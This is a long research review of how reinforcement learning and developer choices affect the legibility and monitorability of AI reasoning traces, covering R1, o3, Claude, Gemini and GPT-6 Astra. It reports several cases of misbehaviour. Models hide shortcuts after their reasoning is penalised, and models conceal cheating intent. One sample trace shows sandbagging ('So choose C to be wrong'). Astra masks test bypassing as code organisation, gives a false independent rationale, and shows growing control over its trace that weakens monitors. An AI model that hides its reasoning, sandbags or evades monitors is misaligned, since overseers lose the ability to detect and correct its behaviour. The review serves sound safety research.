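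They tested the idea on three small base models, using GSM8K. They trained each model with RLVR and, separately, with SFT on human-written solutions. They ran each combination with five random seeds, for a total of 30 runs.

After answering a question, the base models went on to invent another question and answer that too, but the reward counted only the last answer. The researchers therefore recorded whether the first answer was right. A model that often got the first answer right could gain a lot of reward just by learning to stop there.

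To measure legibility, they cut each trace at ten points and showed the pieces, without the question, to three small instruct models. These models had to predict the answer that the model that wrote the trace would give, whether or not it was correct. A negative legibility figure in the table means that RLVR traces were harder for the small models to follow than SFT traces.

| | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
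|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, first answer correct | 6% | 2% | 41% |
| Base model, last answer correct | 2% | 1% | 20% |
| Accuracy after RLVR | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| Accuracy after SFT | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| Legibility, RLVR minus SFT | −0.24 | −0.17 | 0.02 |
| The same, at similar accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | 0.01 |
| Legibility to models from other seeds, RLVR minus SFT | −0.17 | −0.09 | 0.56 |

Qwen could already solve many of the problems. About two-thirds of its gain under RLVR came from learning to stop, and its traces stayed as legible as those from SFT. Llama and Gemma had to learn much more, and their RLVR traces were less legible. The difference remained when the researchers compared checkpoints with similar accuracy. This fits the hypothesis, but with only three models, something else about Qwen could be responsible.

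The drift is mild. After RLVR, Llama writes "The total cost of the dog is $100" in a problem where $100 is the price of grooming the dog. Another trace has the subtraction in the wrong order, "2 - 25 = 23". When Gemma works out how many friends two girls have together, it gives one of them "50 + 50 = 100 friends", although she has 50, and still ends with the correct total. People can read all these sentences, but the traces are hard to follow because some statements are false or refer to the wrong thing. The test therefore partly measures bad reasoning as well as strange language.

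Llama and Gemma models trained by RLVR were also worse than their SFT counterparts at following traces from other seeds. Sullivan and Koller conclude that each RLVR run develops its own way of writing, so even a model trained on the same data may be a poor monitor of another. But the comparison favours SFT, because all the SFT models had copied the same human solutions, which gave them a common style. RLVR runs share a base model but have no common examples, so the resulting models could differ more without any of them inventing new language. For Qwen, the RLVR models followed one another's traces better than the SFT models did.

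### Attempts to train illegible reasoning

The Sullivan and Koller runs didn't try to change the reasoning text, but a group in the SPAR research programme tried to make reasoning illegible, hoping to study a model that thinks usefully in text people can't read. In *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, they applied more RL to two small models distilled from R1, mostly on GSM8K and the larger Big-Math collection. They varied the sampling temperature, the KL term and the length of text that the reward favoured.

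High temperature was the most effective. At a temperature of 1.5, with a small bonus for varied output, several runs kept or improved their accuracy while the models wrote more and more nonsense. A model might correctly work out how much a girl needs to save for a phone, but scatter scraps of code and characters from half a dozen alphabets through its sentences. At 1.3, or without the bonus, the researchers saw little or none of this on GSM8K.

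A simplified calculation shows why temperature matters so much. Suppose a model gives one sensible token nearly all the probability, and gives each of 100,000 irrelevant tokens a one-in-a-billion chance. It picks an irrelevant token 0.01% of the time at a temperature of 1, about 1% of the time at 1.3, and 9% of the time at 1.5. At the higher temperatures, almost every response contains some irrelevant tokens, including the correct responses, so RL reinforces those tokens too.

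The models seemed to learn to work around the nonsense tokens without using them to reason. The tokens mostly replaced filler, and all the steps needed for the answer remained in plain language between them. One model wrote "FFFFFF need to find the total number of walnut trees" and solved the problem. The researchers did not formally test whether the nonsense helped. They suggest testing this by training one copy of the base model on the traces as written and another on the same traces with the nonsense removed, then comparing the results.

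Some nonsense tokens, including "Schedulers" and "Illuminate", appeared in several runs with different random seeds, whereas runs with different seeds diverged in Sullivan and Koller's experiment. The overlap might mean that the distilled model was already more likely to produce certain tokens. After a longer run on Big-Math at temperature 1.5, even without the bonus, the nonsense persisted when the researchers lowered the temperature to 1 for testing, so the model had learned to produce it.

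The SPAR group also reversed the KL penalty, so that the models earned reward for moving away from the reference model. The models earned this reward easily by solving the problem in clear English and then filling hundreds of tokens with repeated punctuation. At a temperature of 0.3, a model trained with the reversed term often stayed fully legible to the end, probably because it seldom sampled strange text that RL could reinforce.

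In these experiments, tight length budgets made the reasoning worse rather than producing a private shorthand. One model trained on about 30,000 problems with a budget of 50 tokens learned to write exactly 50 tokens, with sentences such as "The speed of A and B are known", and then guessed. When the researchers reduced the budget gradually, responses shrank to about 180 tokens and remained generally legible, but accuracy fell from a peak of 80% to 47%.

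A reader of the post reported that a minimum length can cause the opposite problem. The reader had trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to forecast events, and its traces kept shrinking because the task was too hard for reasoning to help. Penalising the model for straying from about 1,000 tokens produced strange, rambling prose, and a target of about 1,600 produced complete gibberish. A looser target of 600, give or take 400, left the text normal. This is only an anecdote, as the reader had deleted the logs, but it is plausible. A model that must write more than it can use has to add filler, which lowers its reward only if it makes the final answer worse.

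The small models in these experiments were trained with adapters instead of being fully retrained, and most runs were short. Another commenter expects a model that keeps producing gibberish to eventually learn to make some use of it, because it is there. The experiments can't rule that out.

### Is drift the default?

Researchers disagree about whether heavy RL makes reasoning harder to read when developers do nothing to protect its wording. One worry is that models will invent a compressed language because it lets them think in fewer tokens. 1a3orn examines this worry in a post, using traces from DeepSeek V3.2, whose developers penalised long responses. In these traces, the model works on puzzles about the order of events named after animals.

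V3.2's sentences get shorter as a trace goes on. The model drops verbs and the spaces after commas, and sometimes inserts a Chinese word. It also abbreviates the animals' names, which shortens the text but uses more tokens. "Dog" is one token and "Dg" is two, and the same is true of "Fish" and "Fs". In one 92-token passage, restoring the full words reduced the count to 89. Pressure to save tokens therefore wouldn't explain these abbreviations, though a person might use them to save keystrokes.

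The Chinese also looks human. One trace contains 也不知到, which is meaningless but sounds the same as 也不知道 ("don't know either"). People make this mistake when they type Chinese by its pronunciation and pick the wrong character. A model doesn't type, so it must have learned the error from human text. 1a3orn concludes that V3.2 is imitating human notes, and that other open models do much the same.

This is good evidence against an efficient new language in V3.2, but not against ordinary drift. One critic points out that "disclaim disclaim" is neither shorter nor more expressive than English. o3's writing may have drifted simply because nothing prevented it. 1a3orn agrees that the post doesn't argue against this kind of drift but considers it unlikely to be a lasting problem.

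Schoen argues that drift is the default. He says that when only the outcome earns reward, words gradually take on new meanings, as they did in o3, and that this is enough to mislead a reader. He compares the result to his own hurried notes, which other people might not understand. He does not claim that RL creates an alien language or endless loops. If he is right, readable traces from other companies may mean that their developers trained the text to be readable, deliberately or by accident, which is one possible explanation for Claude's traces.

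nostalgebraist replies that o3 is the exception. Models from at least ten other families write far more clearly, including some that are more capable than o3 or probably had more RL. R1-Zero is an especially useful case, because it had no fine-tuning on clear traces, yet nostalgebraist recalls its reasoning as much easier to read than o3's. nostalgebraist thinks legibility depends on details such as the model's starting point, and that current levels of capability don't push it strongly in either direction.

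nostalgebraist also objects that Schoen's view is hard to test. If an illegible trace supports it and a legible one only shows that the developer must have intervened, no finished model could count against it. The objection is fair, but it works in both directions. Most developers don't disclose what pressure they put on their traces, so a legible model is weak evidence that RL leaves wording alone.

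OpenAI's later models don't add much independent evidence either. 1a3orn suspects that OpenAI trained the GPT-5 series partly on o3's traces, which would have passed on words such as "marinade" by imitation. If so, the whole series may reflect what happened in one RL run.

R1-Zero shows that RL without examples can leave text hard to read, and o3 shows that a model's vocabulary can change a great deal during RL. Neither shows how often a long run ends up like o3. To find out, a developer would have to start from a base model that had never seen another model's reasoning, reward only the answers, and publish traces from checkpoints throughout the run. Such a run could also test a prediction of Sullivan and Koller's hypothesis, that the wording should change most while the model is learning tasks it could not do before, and little while it is only becoming more reliable.

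## How do developers' other choices change what a reader sees?

Two models with the same amount of reinforcement learning (RL) can produce very different reasoning text. Developers choose the example traces, may reward short or single-language reasoning, sometimes let graders read the trace, and decide how much of it to show. DeepSeek has described enough of its choices to show that much of R1's chatty style was deliberate. Outsiders mostly have to guess how such choices shaped the reasoning text of closed models such as Anthropic's Claude.

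### How DeepSeek shaped R1's style

R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single trace. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, this happened because the base model was trained on text in several languages, mainly those two. Mixing was a particular problem when the RL prompts came in more than one language.

DeepSeek first addressed this in the fine-tuning data it used before R1's own RL. Its researchers gathered thousands of prompts, sampled several R1-Zero solutions to each, and kept those with a correct answer and a readable format. Human annotators rewrote some of the traces in a more natural, conversational style. A language model then rewrote many more using these as examples, and people checked the results. To remove language mixing, the researchers also had DeepSeek-V3 translate each trace into the language of its question.

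The rewriting also changed the pronouns in the reasoning. R1-Zero tends to write "we" or avoid first-person pronouns, while R1 more often writes "I". DeepSeek's motive was mainly commercial, because users find first-person reasoning more intuitive and engaging. The company warns that this style may also make people trust the model more than they should, and that the "vivid reasoning patterns" mostly reflect DeepSeek's engineering.

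For a second round of fine-tuning, DeepSeek removed traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. For everyday requests, it asked for short paragraphs, a conversational tone and no technical formatting. It also prepared examples for trivial sums, such as 5 + 4, with only three sentences of reasoning. If R1 answers an easy question briefly, it may simply be following examples like these.

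During RL, DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the trace

For an English question, a trace with 5% Chinese words gets a language reward of 0.95, and one entirely in English gets 1. A correct answer adds a reward of 1. GRPO can magnify the small difference in language because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in a group. Suppose all the answers in a group are correct, but half the traces are entirely in English and half are 5% Chinese. The advantages are then +1 and −1, as large as if half the answers had been wrong. If half the answers are wrong, the same difference in language counts about a twentieth as much. The language reward would therefore affect wording most on problems the model already solves.

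DeepSeek tested the language-consistency reward on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1. Without the reward, the model's traces mixed languages more and more as RL went on. With it, the traces stayed in one language, while performance was about the same in mathematics and slightly worse in coding. These results come from a much smaller model than R1, though people often cite them as the performance R1 itself lost in exchange for readable reasoning.

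R1's developers also graded some of the reasoning directly. For ordinary requests, they used a reward model that scored the helpfulness of the final answer alone, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. For safety, they used another reward model that scored the whole response, including the trace. These rewards applied only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's second RL stage, but because of them, the finished model's reasoning style doesn't show what rewarding answers alone would produce.

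### Rewards for shorter reasoning

When the reward depends only on the answer, a correct answer earns the same after 50 tokens as after 2,000 (*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, 2026). Long traces cost money to generate and keep users waiting, so developers have a strong reason to add a length term to the reward.

Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, tested one of the earliest versions. A wrong response earns 0, and a correct one earns

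1 − α × S[(length − m) / s]

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths of the correct responses to that problem. S is a curve that rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose α is 0.2, m is 2,000 tokens and s is 1,000. A correct response then earns about 0.95 if it has 1,000 tokens, 0.90 if it has 2,000 and 0.85 if it has 3,000. However long it is, it earns more than 0.8, so a correct response always beats a wrong one. Comparing responses only with others to the same problem prevents the penalty from punishing hard problems for needing more work.

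The researchers applied 100 steps of this training to distilled R1 models. The results for the 7-billion-parameter model were:

| Test | Change in tokens | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school problems) | about −50% | little change |
| MATH-500 | −30%, from about 4,000 to 2,800 | about 1 point lower |
| AIME 2024 | −16% | slightly higher |

The original model reasoned for more than a page when asked "How much is 1+1?" After training with a length reward, it reached the answer within a few tokens. Arora and Zanette explain that the model learns to stop once it has the answer, instead of solving easy problems in several ways as it did before. Phrases such as "let me double-check" tend to appear in those repeated solutions, so the reward probably removes many of them, although the researchers did not count such phrases.

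RL shortened the traces on MATH and AIME even without the penalty (α = 0), perhaps because the models had been distilled but never trained with RL, or because the training problems were too easy. RL without the penalty is therefore a fairer baseline for measuring the penalty's effect. Against that baseline, setting α to 0.2 cut tokens by 77% on GSM8K but only 22% on AIME, so the penalty shortened traces by a larger proportion on easier problems.

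Arora and Zanette also found that GRPO's division by the standard deviation can defeat a mild penalty. If every response to a problem is correct, only their lengths distinguish them. Dividing by the spread cancels α, so a weak penalty pushes as hard as a strong one. When the researchers included the division, the traces shortened so quickly that accuracy collapsed. They therefore left it out. (This is separate from GRPO's built-in length bias, which comes from dividing by the number of tokens.)

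NVIDIA researchers later achieved larger cuts in *DLER* (2025), shortening outputs by more than 70% with better accuracy than earlier shortening methods. They used the simplest possible penalty, cutting off any response that exceeded a limit. They argue that such penalties had hurt accuracy before because of poor RL optimisation, not because the penalties were too crude. Their recipe includes computing the spread of rewards over a whole batch, which avoids the problem of a group whose responses differ only in length.

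Penalising only correct responses for length, as Arora and Zanette did, also seems to make training more stable. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* cites the Short-RL method as evidence and calls the reason an open question. One plausible reason is that penalising long wrong responses rewards a model for giving up early on problems it might have solved.

Asking for brevity in the prompt is less effective, at least for R1. Marjanović and colleagues found that R1 had trouble keeping to a token budget stated in the prompt. In a small experiment, they rewarded a model for keeping to a budget and found a trade-off between staying within the limit and answering correctly.

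Terse reasoning in a product may therefore reflect a decision about cost. A model trained with a lot of RL could still write short traces if its developer rewarded shorter ones late in training.

### When graders read the reasoning

Developers sometimes influence traces by accident. Many RL tasks have no answer that a program can check, so a language model grades the response. If the grader also receives the trace, it may reward reasoning that looks good. OpenAI generally tries to avoid this. *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* (OpenAI, December 2025) describes the trace as a private space where the model can think anything without punishment.

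In 2026, OpenAI reported that graders had read the traces during some of the RL for several recent models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the trajectories (complete attempts at a task). Before publication, OpenAI shared a draft with the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, whose assessment appears in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*.

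OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability, which is how well an observer can predict a model's behaviour from its reasoning and actions. Its researchers compared graders that could see the traces with graders that could not, and found no measurable difference in the scores. A general measure of monitorability also stayed roughly constant over the affected stages. The researchers repeated the training for a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and the measure was unaffected, but they did not repeat it for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

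Redwood mostly agreed. Its reviewer estimated that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused. The remaining worry is about rare statements. Suppose the model wrote that it wanted power in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader marked it down only for those. Training might teach the model to stop writing such things while the average scores and the general measure hardly moved. This would involve only 15 trajectories in a million (the review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently through an arithmetic slip), but OpenAI's runs are so large that this could still be more RL than most published experiments on the subject used. Redwood put the chance that the models had learned to suppress signs of misaligned goals at perhaps 3%.

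Google's October 2026 report *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The change would have looked like a large improvement to anyone who read only the traces.

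The two findings are compatible because the graders put different pressures on the text. OpenAI's graders had access to the traces, but their scores barely seemed to depend on them, and a trace that doesn't affect the score has no influence on training. Google's penalty, by contrast, depended directly on what the model wrote about a particular behaviour.

Penalising a model for mentioning shortcuts, even if the aim is to encourage honest work, can make hiding them the most rewarded option. In an invented example, a shortcut earns 1, honest work earns 0.6 on average because it sometimes fails, and mentioning a shortcut reduces the reward by 0.5. A model that takes the shortcut and admits it gets 0.5, less than for honest work, while one that takes it silently gets 1. If honest work had earned more than the shortcut, the penalty would have given the model no reason to hide anything.

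The companies also measured different things. Google counted a specific behaviour and checked whether the trace mentioned it. OpenAI relied partly on a broad measure, which could miss a change confined to one rare topic. Google's result shows the kind of damage that a broad measure might overlook, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI's accident did such damage.

OpenAI had seen a similar effect in deliberate experiments. It found in 2025 that training a model to keep thoughts of cheating out of its trace can improve performance for a while, but leaves some of the cheating and can teach the model to hide its intent, according to a passage quoted in the blogger thezvi's *The Most Forbidden Technique*. Google now avoids using the output of its trace monitors as a training signal, according to a passage from its Argon safety report quoted in thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*.

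### Why is Claude's reasoning so readable?

Claude was the only reasoning model in Jose's study that never produced illegible passages. People have proposed several explanations, but no one has tested any of them directly.

| Explanation | What is known | What is conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Claude had less RL | Outsiders don't know how much RL Claude models had | That it was less than for o3 or R1, and that this kept the text clear |
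| Training touched the traces | Anthropic has reported several accidents | That they made the traces more readable |
| Training on outputs spilled over | Researchers have seen this happen in other models | How large the effect is in Claude |
| Claude learned from earlier models' traces | OpenAI sometimes fine-tunes models on earlier models' outputs | That Anthropic does the same, and that it explains the style |

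The first explanation is the weakest. It began largely as a question from readers who noticed that Claude's reasoning looked more ordinary than that of DeepSeek's and OpenAI's models. Nostalgebraist's comparison of model families suggests that clear reasoning text is poor evidence of light training.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists cases in which Anthropic accidentally exposed models' reasoning traces to the reward during training. One technical error exposed about 8% of the traces for Claude Mythos and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error affected a much smaller number of episodes near the end of Opus 4.6's training. An earlier exposure, for Opus 4, resulted from a miscommunication.

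A grader that prefers polite, orderly text could have made these models' reasoning more polite and orderly. But as nostalgebraist has objected, letting a grader see some traces, without instructions on how to judge them, does not obviously influence the reasoning more than fine-tuning on the traces themselves. OpenAI fine-tuned o3 on reasoning traces, and its text became more repetitive.

Spillover can happen even if no grader ever reads the reasoning. The same network writes the reasoning and the answer, so rewarding clear, friendly answers can also make the reasoning clearer and friendlier. Redwood thinks that both spillover and training on earlier models' outputs could plausibly have mattered more for OpenAI's models than the small amount of accidental grading of reasoning. Bronson Schoen guesses that spillover has affected every Claude reasoning model, and that the training on traces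 before Sonnet 4.5 mattered no more than spillover did.

A model that learns from an earlier model's traces could keep their style long after the original cause is gone. If one generation of models writes tidy traces and the next starts by imitating them, the next may also write tidily even if its own RL puts no pressure on the text. One reader of Redwood's review suggested that fine-tuning on traces might also teach a model that its reasoning is supposed to look nice, and so discourage it from writing about bad intentions.

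More than one of these explanations could be true. A style that arose by accident in one generation of models could pass to the next through its training data, and spillover could reinforce it in both. The readability of the released models cannot show which influence mattered. To find out, Anthropic would have to train otherwise identical models with and without each influence and compare their traces.

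### Summaries and hidden traces

A developer can also change what readers see by editing or withholding the trace. Anthropic's policy has changed more than once. When it released Claude Sonnet 3.7 in early 2025, it showed the model's raw reasoning. With the Claude 4 models, it began to use a smaller model to condense long traces. It announced that only about 5% of traces needed this and that the rest were short enough to show in full. Its later documentation for developers distinguishes more sharply between Sonnet 3.7, which returns its full thinking, and Claude 4 models, which return summarised thinking. Both accounts could be true if the software passes short traces through unchanged. The system card for Sonnet 4.5 repeated that users saw the vast majority of traces in full.

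However, a small share of traces can contain most of the text. Suppose 95 traces have 500 tokens each and five have 20,000. Summarising only the five long ones would hide about two-thirds of what the model wrote. Long traces are also where a model is more likely to be stuck on a hard problem, repeat itself or drift into strange wording, so readers who judge it by its unsummarised traces see mostly its tidier reasoning.

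Other companies have made different choices:

- OpenAI, which hid o1's traces, offers summaries in its later products.
- DeepSeek showed R1's traces to users.
- Google at first made Gemini 2.5's traces accessible, according to Marjanović and colleagues, but soon replaced them with summaries.

In 2026, the usual practice for closed models is still to show a summary or nothing.

A summary can have its own style. In the forum post *Gemini Flash 2.5 Thought Summaries are often rude*, a developer describes asking Gemini 2.5 Flash for the capital of France. The thought summary began with the heading "Here's the Answer, As You Already Know" and went on, "Seriously? That's basic geography." The post is only an anecdote, but it illustrates how a user can't check whether the sarcasm comes from Gemini's reasoning or from the way the summary was written.

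### Rewarding traces for being informative

Some researchers want to train traces on purpose, but for their usefulness to a monitor and not for their style. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, a 2026 conference paper, bases this on mutual information, which measures how much a trace reduces a reader's uncertainty about the output:

information = uncertainty about the output given the prompt − uncertainty given the prompt and the trace

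Suppose a model asked to write a program cheats on the tests half the time. Before seeing the trace, a reader has 1 bit of uncertainty about whether it will cheat. If the trace lets the reader predict this with 90% confidence, about 0.47 bits remain, so the trace has removed about 0.53 bits.

The paper shows that a monitor needs this information but that having it is not enough. A model could write "marinade" whenever it planned to cheat and never otherwise. The trace would then contain full information about whether the model planned to cheat, but a monitor that didn't know the code would learn nothing from it. The researchers call this an information gap. A monitor can also understand a trace and still judge it badly, which they call elicitation error.

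Researchers have proposed two kinds of reward to make reasoning traces easier to monitor. The first rewards the model for traces from which a monitor correctly identifies a behaviour, such as cheating on tests. This targets monitor accuracy directly, but someone must label whether the behaviour occurred in each training case. The second rewards mutual information between the trace and the output. It needs no such labels, so it is more practical. In several test environments, these rewards made monitors more accurate and kept the traces from degenerating, even when the researchers also trained the model against a monitor. They also reduced cheating in tasks where the original reward was flawed.

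The "marinade" example suggests a possible weakness in the second method. A private code can be just as informative as plain English, so a reward for information alone does not favor words that people understand. The size of the problem would depend largely on how the developer estimates the information, especially on whether the reader used for the estimate can interpret only ordinary language.

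## Does more reinforcement learning make reasoning easier or harder to monitor?

Through the end of 2025, more reinforcement learning (RL) seemed to leave reasoning about as easy to monitor as before, or slightly easier. But the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and the model's control over its chain of thought grew during RL. RL is only part of the explanation, because Astra can do much more without writing any reasoning, and that ability seems to come largely from pretraining and architecture.

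### Readable text and informative text

A monitor, usually a second model, can use a reasoning trace only if the trace is readable and contains the information the monitor needs.

Suppose a prompt asks a medical question and mentions that the patient suspects a particular illness. The model adopts the patient's view, but its trace gives only a tidy medical argument for that diagnosis. A reader can follow the argument but can't tell from it that the patient's opinion decided the answer. A trace written in a private code has the opposite problem, because it is informative but a monitor that doesn't know the code can't read it.

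*Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, introduced the test suite that OpenAI published in December 2025. In these tests, a trace can be monitorable without recording everything the network computed. Illegible passages lower the score only if they hide something the monitor needs.

### How OpenAI measures monitorability

The suite has 13 evaluations with 24 environments in total. Each evaluation needs a known truth to compare with the monitor's judgment, which is hard to obtain for a question such as "Did the hint influence the answer?" Guan and colleagues use three kinds of test to get around this:

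- Intervention evaluations run the same task with and without one change, such as a hint. If the model behaves differently, the change must be responsible, so the monitor should find signs of it in the trace. In one example, the prompt warns the model that showing advanced cybersecurity knowledge will prevent its release, and a trace includes the line "So choose C to be wrong."
- Process evaluations use problems with only a few possible solution paths. If a maths problem requires the Chinese remainder theorem and the model solves it, the monitor should be able to tell from the trace that the model used the theorem.
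- Outcome-property evaluations use results that researchers can label with confidence. If a model passes all the tests in an impossible coding task, it must have subverted the tests, and the monitor has to find evidence of that.

The score multiplies two rates:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

A monitor that catches 80 of 100 cheating attempts and flags 5 of 100 honest attempts scores 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. Flagging everything scores 0, and tossing a coin scores 0.25.

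Accuracy would make it hard to compare models that misbehave at different rates. A monitor that never flags anything is 99% accurate on a model that cheats once in 100 tasks and 50% accurate on one that cheats half the time, while its g-mean² is 0 for both.

The monitor receives only the chain of thought, only the actions and final answer, or all of these. Comparing its performance across the three cases shows how much the reasoning text helps.

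### What large RL runs did up to 2025

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), a group from several companies and institutes, had already warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that monitoring a model's reasoning might not remain possible. They called it a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety.

More RL could make reasoning either easier or harder to monitor. A length limit encourages a model to write less, and the model may learn to avoid lines of thought that tend to end in low reward, even if no grader reads the trace. But RL also favours traces that help the model reach a rewarded answer, so the text should contain much of the thinking behind that answer.

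OpenAI tracked monitorability over two of its frontier RL runs and found that it rose during the first steps, then changed little. The company concluded that RL at the scale then in use did not materially degrade monitorability, but noted that these were only two runs and that much larger ones might still degrade it.

Longer thinking generally made models easier to monitor. RL often lengthens traces, so length might explain some of the early rise in monitorability. Monitors that read only the chain of thought did far better than those that saw only actions and answers, though traces were more informative on some subjects than others. Monitorability was very low on Scruples, a test of reasoning about sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

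*Monitorability as a Free Gift*, a study from February 2026, examined the early rise in monitorability in open models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The rise depended strongly on the training data, particularly its variety and the inclusion of instruction-following tasks, and did not occur in every case. Models could also become better at reasoning without becoming easier to monitor.

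The researchers attributed the gains mainly to sharpening, which made the responses less random, and to closer attention to the prompt, rather than to greater dependence on the written reasoning. A trace can therefore become a better guide to a model's behaviour even if the model could do the task without it.

### Can a model control its own chain of thought?

Monitoring becomes less trustworthy if a model can reshape its reasoning text at will. Researchers measure this ability as CoT controllability, the share of reasoning traces that follow an instruction about how to write them, so a low score is reassuring. For example, a model might have to answer a genetics question without writing "chromosome" in its reasoning, or reason only in lowercase letters.

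In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported results for 13 reasoning models on CoT-Control, which has more than 13,000 such tasks. OpenAI gives a range of 0.1% to 15.4% for "current" frontier models. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* gives the study's full range as from 0.1% for DeepSeek R1 to 36.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The two maximums are probably compatible, because OpenAI's range covers only current models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already a year old.

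The same models followed comparable instructions about their final output 37.8% to 69.3% of the time, so they could understand such instructions. They also often noticed their failures. The Decoder describes a trace in which GPT-5.2, told to avoid the word "XOR", wrote "Oops I wrote 'XOR' in analysis already" and then used the word four more times.

RL training lowered the controllability score of Olmo 3 RL-Zero, an open 7-billion-parameter model, by more than a factor of ten. The reward depended on the final answer, so nothing in training encouraged the model to follow instructions about how to word its reasoning.

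Controllability also fell when models thought for longer. An instruction such as "use only lowercase letters" has to hold in every sentence. If a model has a 99% chance of complying in each sentence, independently of the others, it will comply throughout 61% of 50-sentence traces but only 13% of 200-sentence traces. Comparing scores therefore means little unless the traces have similar lengths, and some of the fall during an RL run could come from longer responses.

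Larger open models had somewhat more control over their reasoning text than smaller ones. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their controllability scores by at most four percentage points. OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to be a major risk at the time, but it began reporting the scores for each new frontier model as an early warning.

### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

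The warning came six months later in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The card compares three models on traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, which removes most of the effect of trace length.

| Model | Traces that followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

The increase appeared on all three sets of questions and all eight types of instruction. It began before Astra, since GPT-5.6 Sol's score was already more than nine times GPT-5.5's. Scores for earlier models are harder to compare. GPT-5.4 Thinking, for instance, scored 0.3%, but on traces of 10,000 characters, which is probably at least twice as long as the later models' traces.

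A reasoning trace can be readable but contain nothing useful. In one example, models were instructed not to reason about the question and to think about anything else. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol discuss the instruction and the question anyway. Astra writes about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then gives the correct answer.

OpenAI also found that Astra was harder to monitor when nobody asked it to change its reasoning. Monitors that read only the chain of thought did worse with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol at most trace lengths, and so did monitors that saw everything. (These scores are not directly comparable with those from 2025. OpenAI used a newer monitor and a method of filtering noisy cases that Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, had introduced in April.)

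Most of the gap came from Astra's shorter traces. At the same medium effort setting, Astra writes much less than GPT-5.6 Sol, and its trace is more often empty or nearly empty. In several environments, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer traces of equal length. That comparison understates the practical loss, because a user who sets both models to "medium" gets less to read from Astra.

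Two environments still showed a gap at longer lengths. In one, a health question comes with a patient's opinion. The opinion shifts Astra's answers, but the reasoning trace contains what looks like an independent reason for them. Astra's final answers mention the opinion more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's do, so a monitor that sees only the answers does better with Astra on this test.

In impossible coding tasks, the difference at short lengths came partly from wording. GPT-5.6 Sol tends to write explicitly that it is bypassing a constraint, whereas Astra often describes the same workaround as ordinary code organisation. OpenAI calls Astra's wording mildly euphemistic but doesn't treat it as proof of deliberate concealment.

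The decline seems to have continued. According to OpenAI's November system card, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests.

### Doing more without written reasoning

A monitor can learn about a model's thinking from its trace only if the model does some of that thinking in text. In the pencil problem, a model that needs to write down 7 × 12 = 84 before subtracting 15 leaves a visible step, while one that can do both calculations inside the network can write "69" at once. The step can disappear this way even if no one trains the model to hide it.

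Researchers call this no-CoT capability, and they measure it by making a model answer without reasoning first. OpenAI found that Astra could do far more tasks this way than earlier models, including tasks that require an immediate numeric answer, where the model can't move its working into the response. The system card cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggesting that the no-CoT time horizon may have grown about tenfold. A time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

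*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the model's time horizon without chain of thought at 8 minutes to an hour, and probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because the existing tasks had become too easy for Astra.

This ability probably depends heavily on pretraining. Developers measure how well a base model predicts text by its perplexity:

perplexity = exp[−(1/T) Σ log p(yₜ | earlier tokens)]

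where T is the number of tokens in a test text and p is the probability the model gives to each token that actually comes next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens each time. Lower is better.

A model has to do the arithmetic internally to predict the token after "7 × 12 − 15 =". Predicting at least some kinds of text better therefore requires more calculation inside the network. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) compiles evidence that base-model perplexity correlates strongly with what the fine-tuned models can do without written reasoning. The correlation alone can't show that perplexity is the cause, because newer base models also differ in their data and design.

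An earlier experiment by OpenAI controlled for more of these differences. It trained a family of models whose pretraining compute spanned a hundredfold range, then applied RL to each on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks. A small model that reasoned for longer could nearly match the capability of a large model that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra computing power needed to run the small model, together with its slightly lower capability, a "monitorability tax". OpenAI trained each model only once, and one of them didn't fit the trend well.

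Architecture can have a similar effect to pretraining. A looped transformer passes its internal activity through the same layers several times before producing a token, so it can do more calculation per token. draganover cites a press report that Astra has this design.

### Does the November study contradict the March result?

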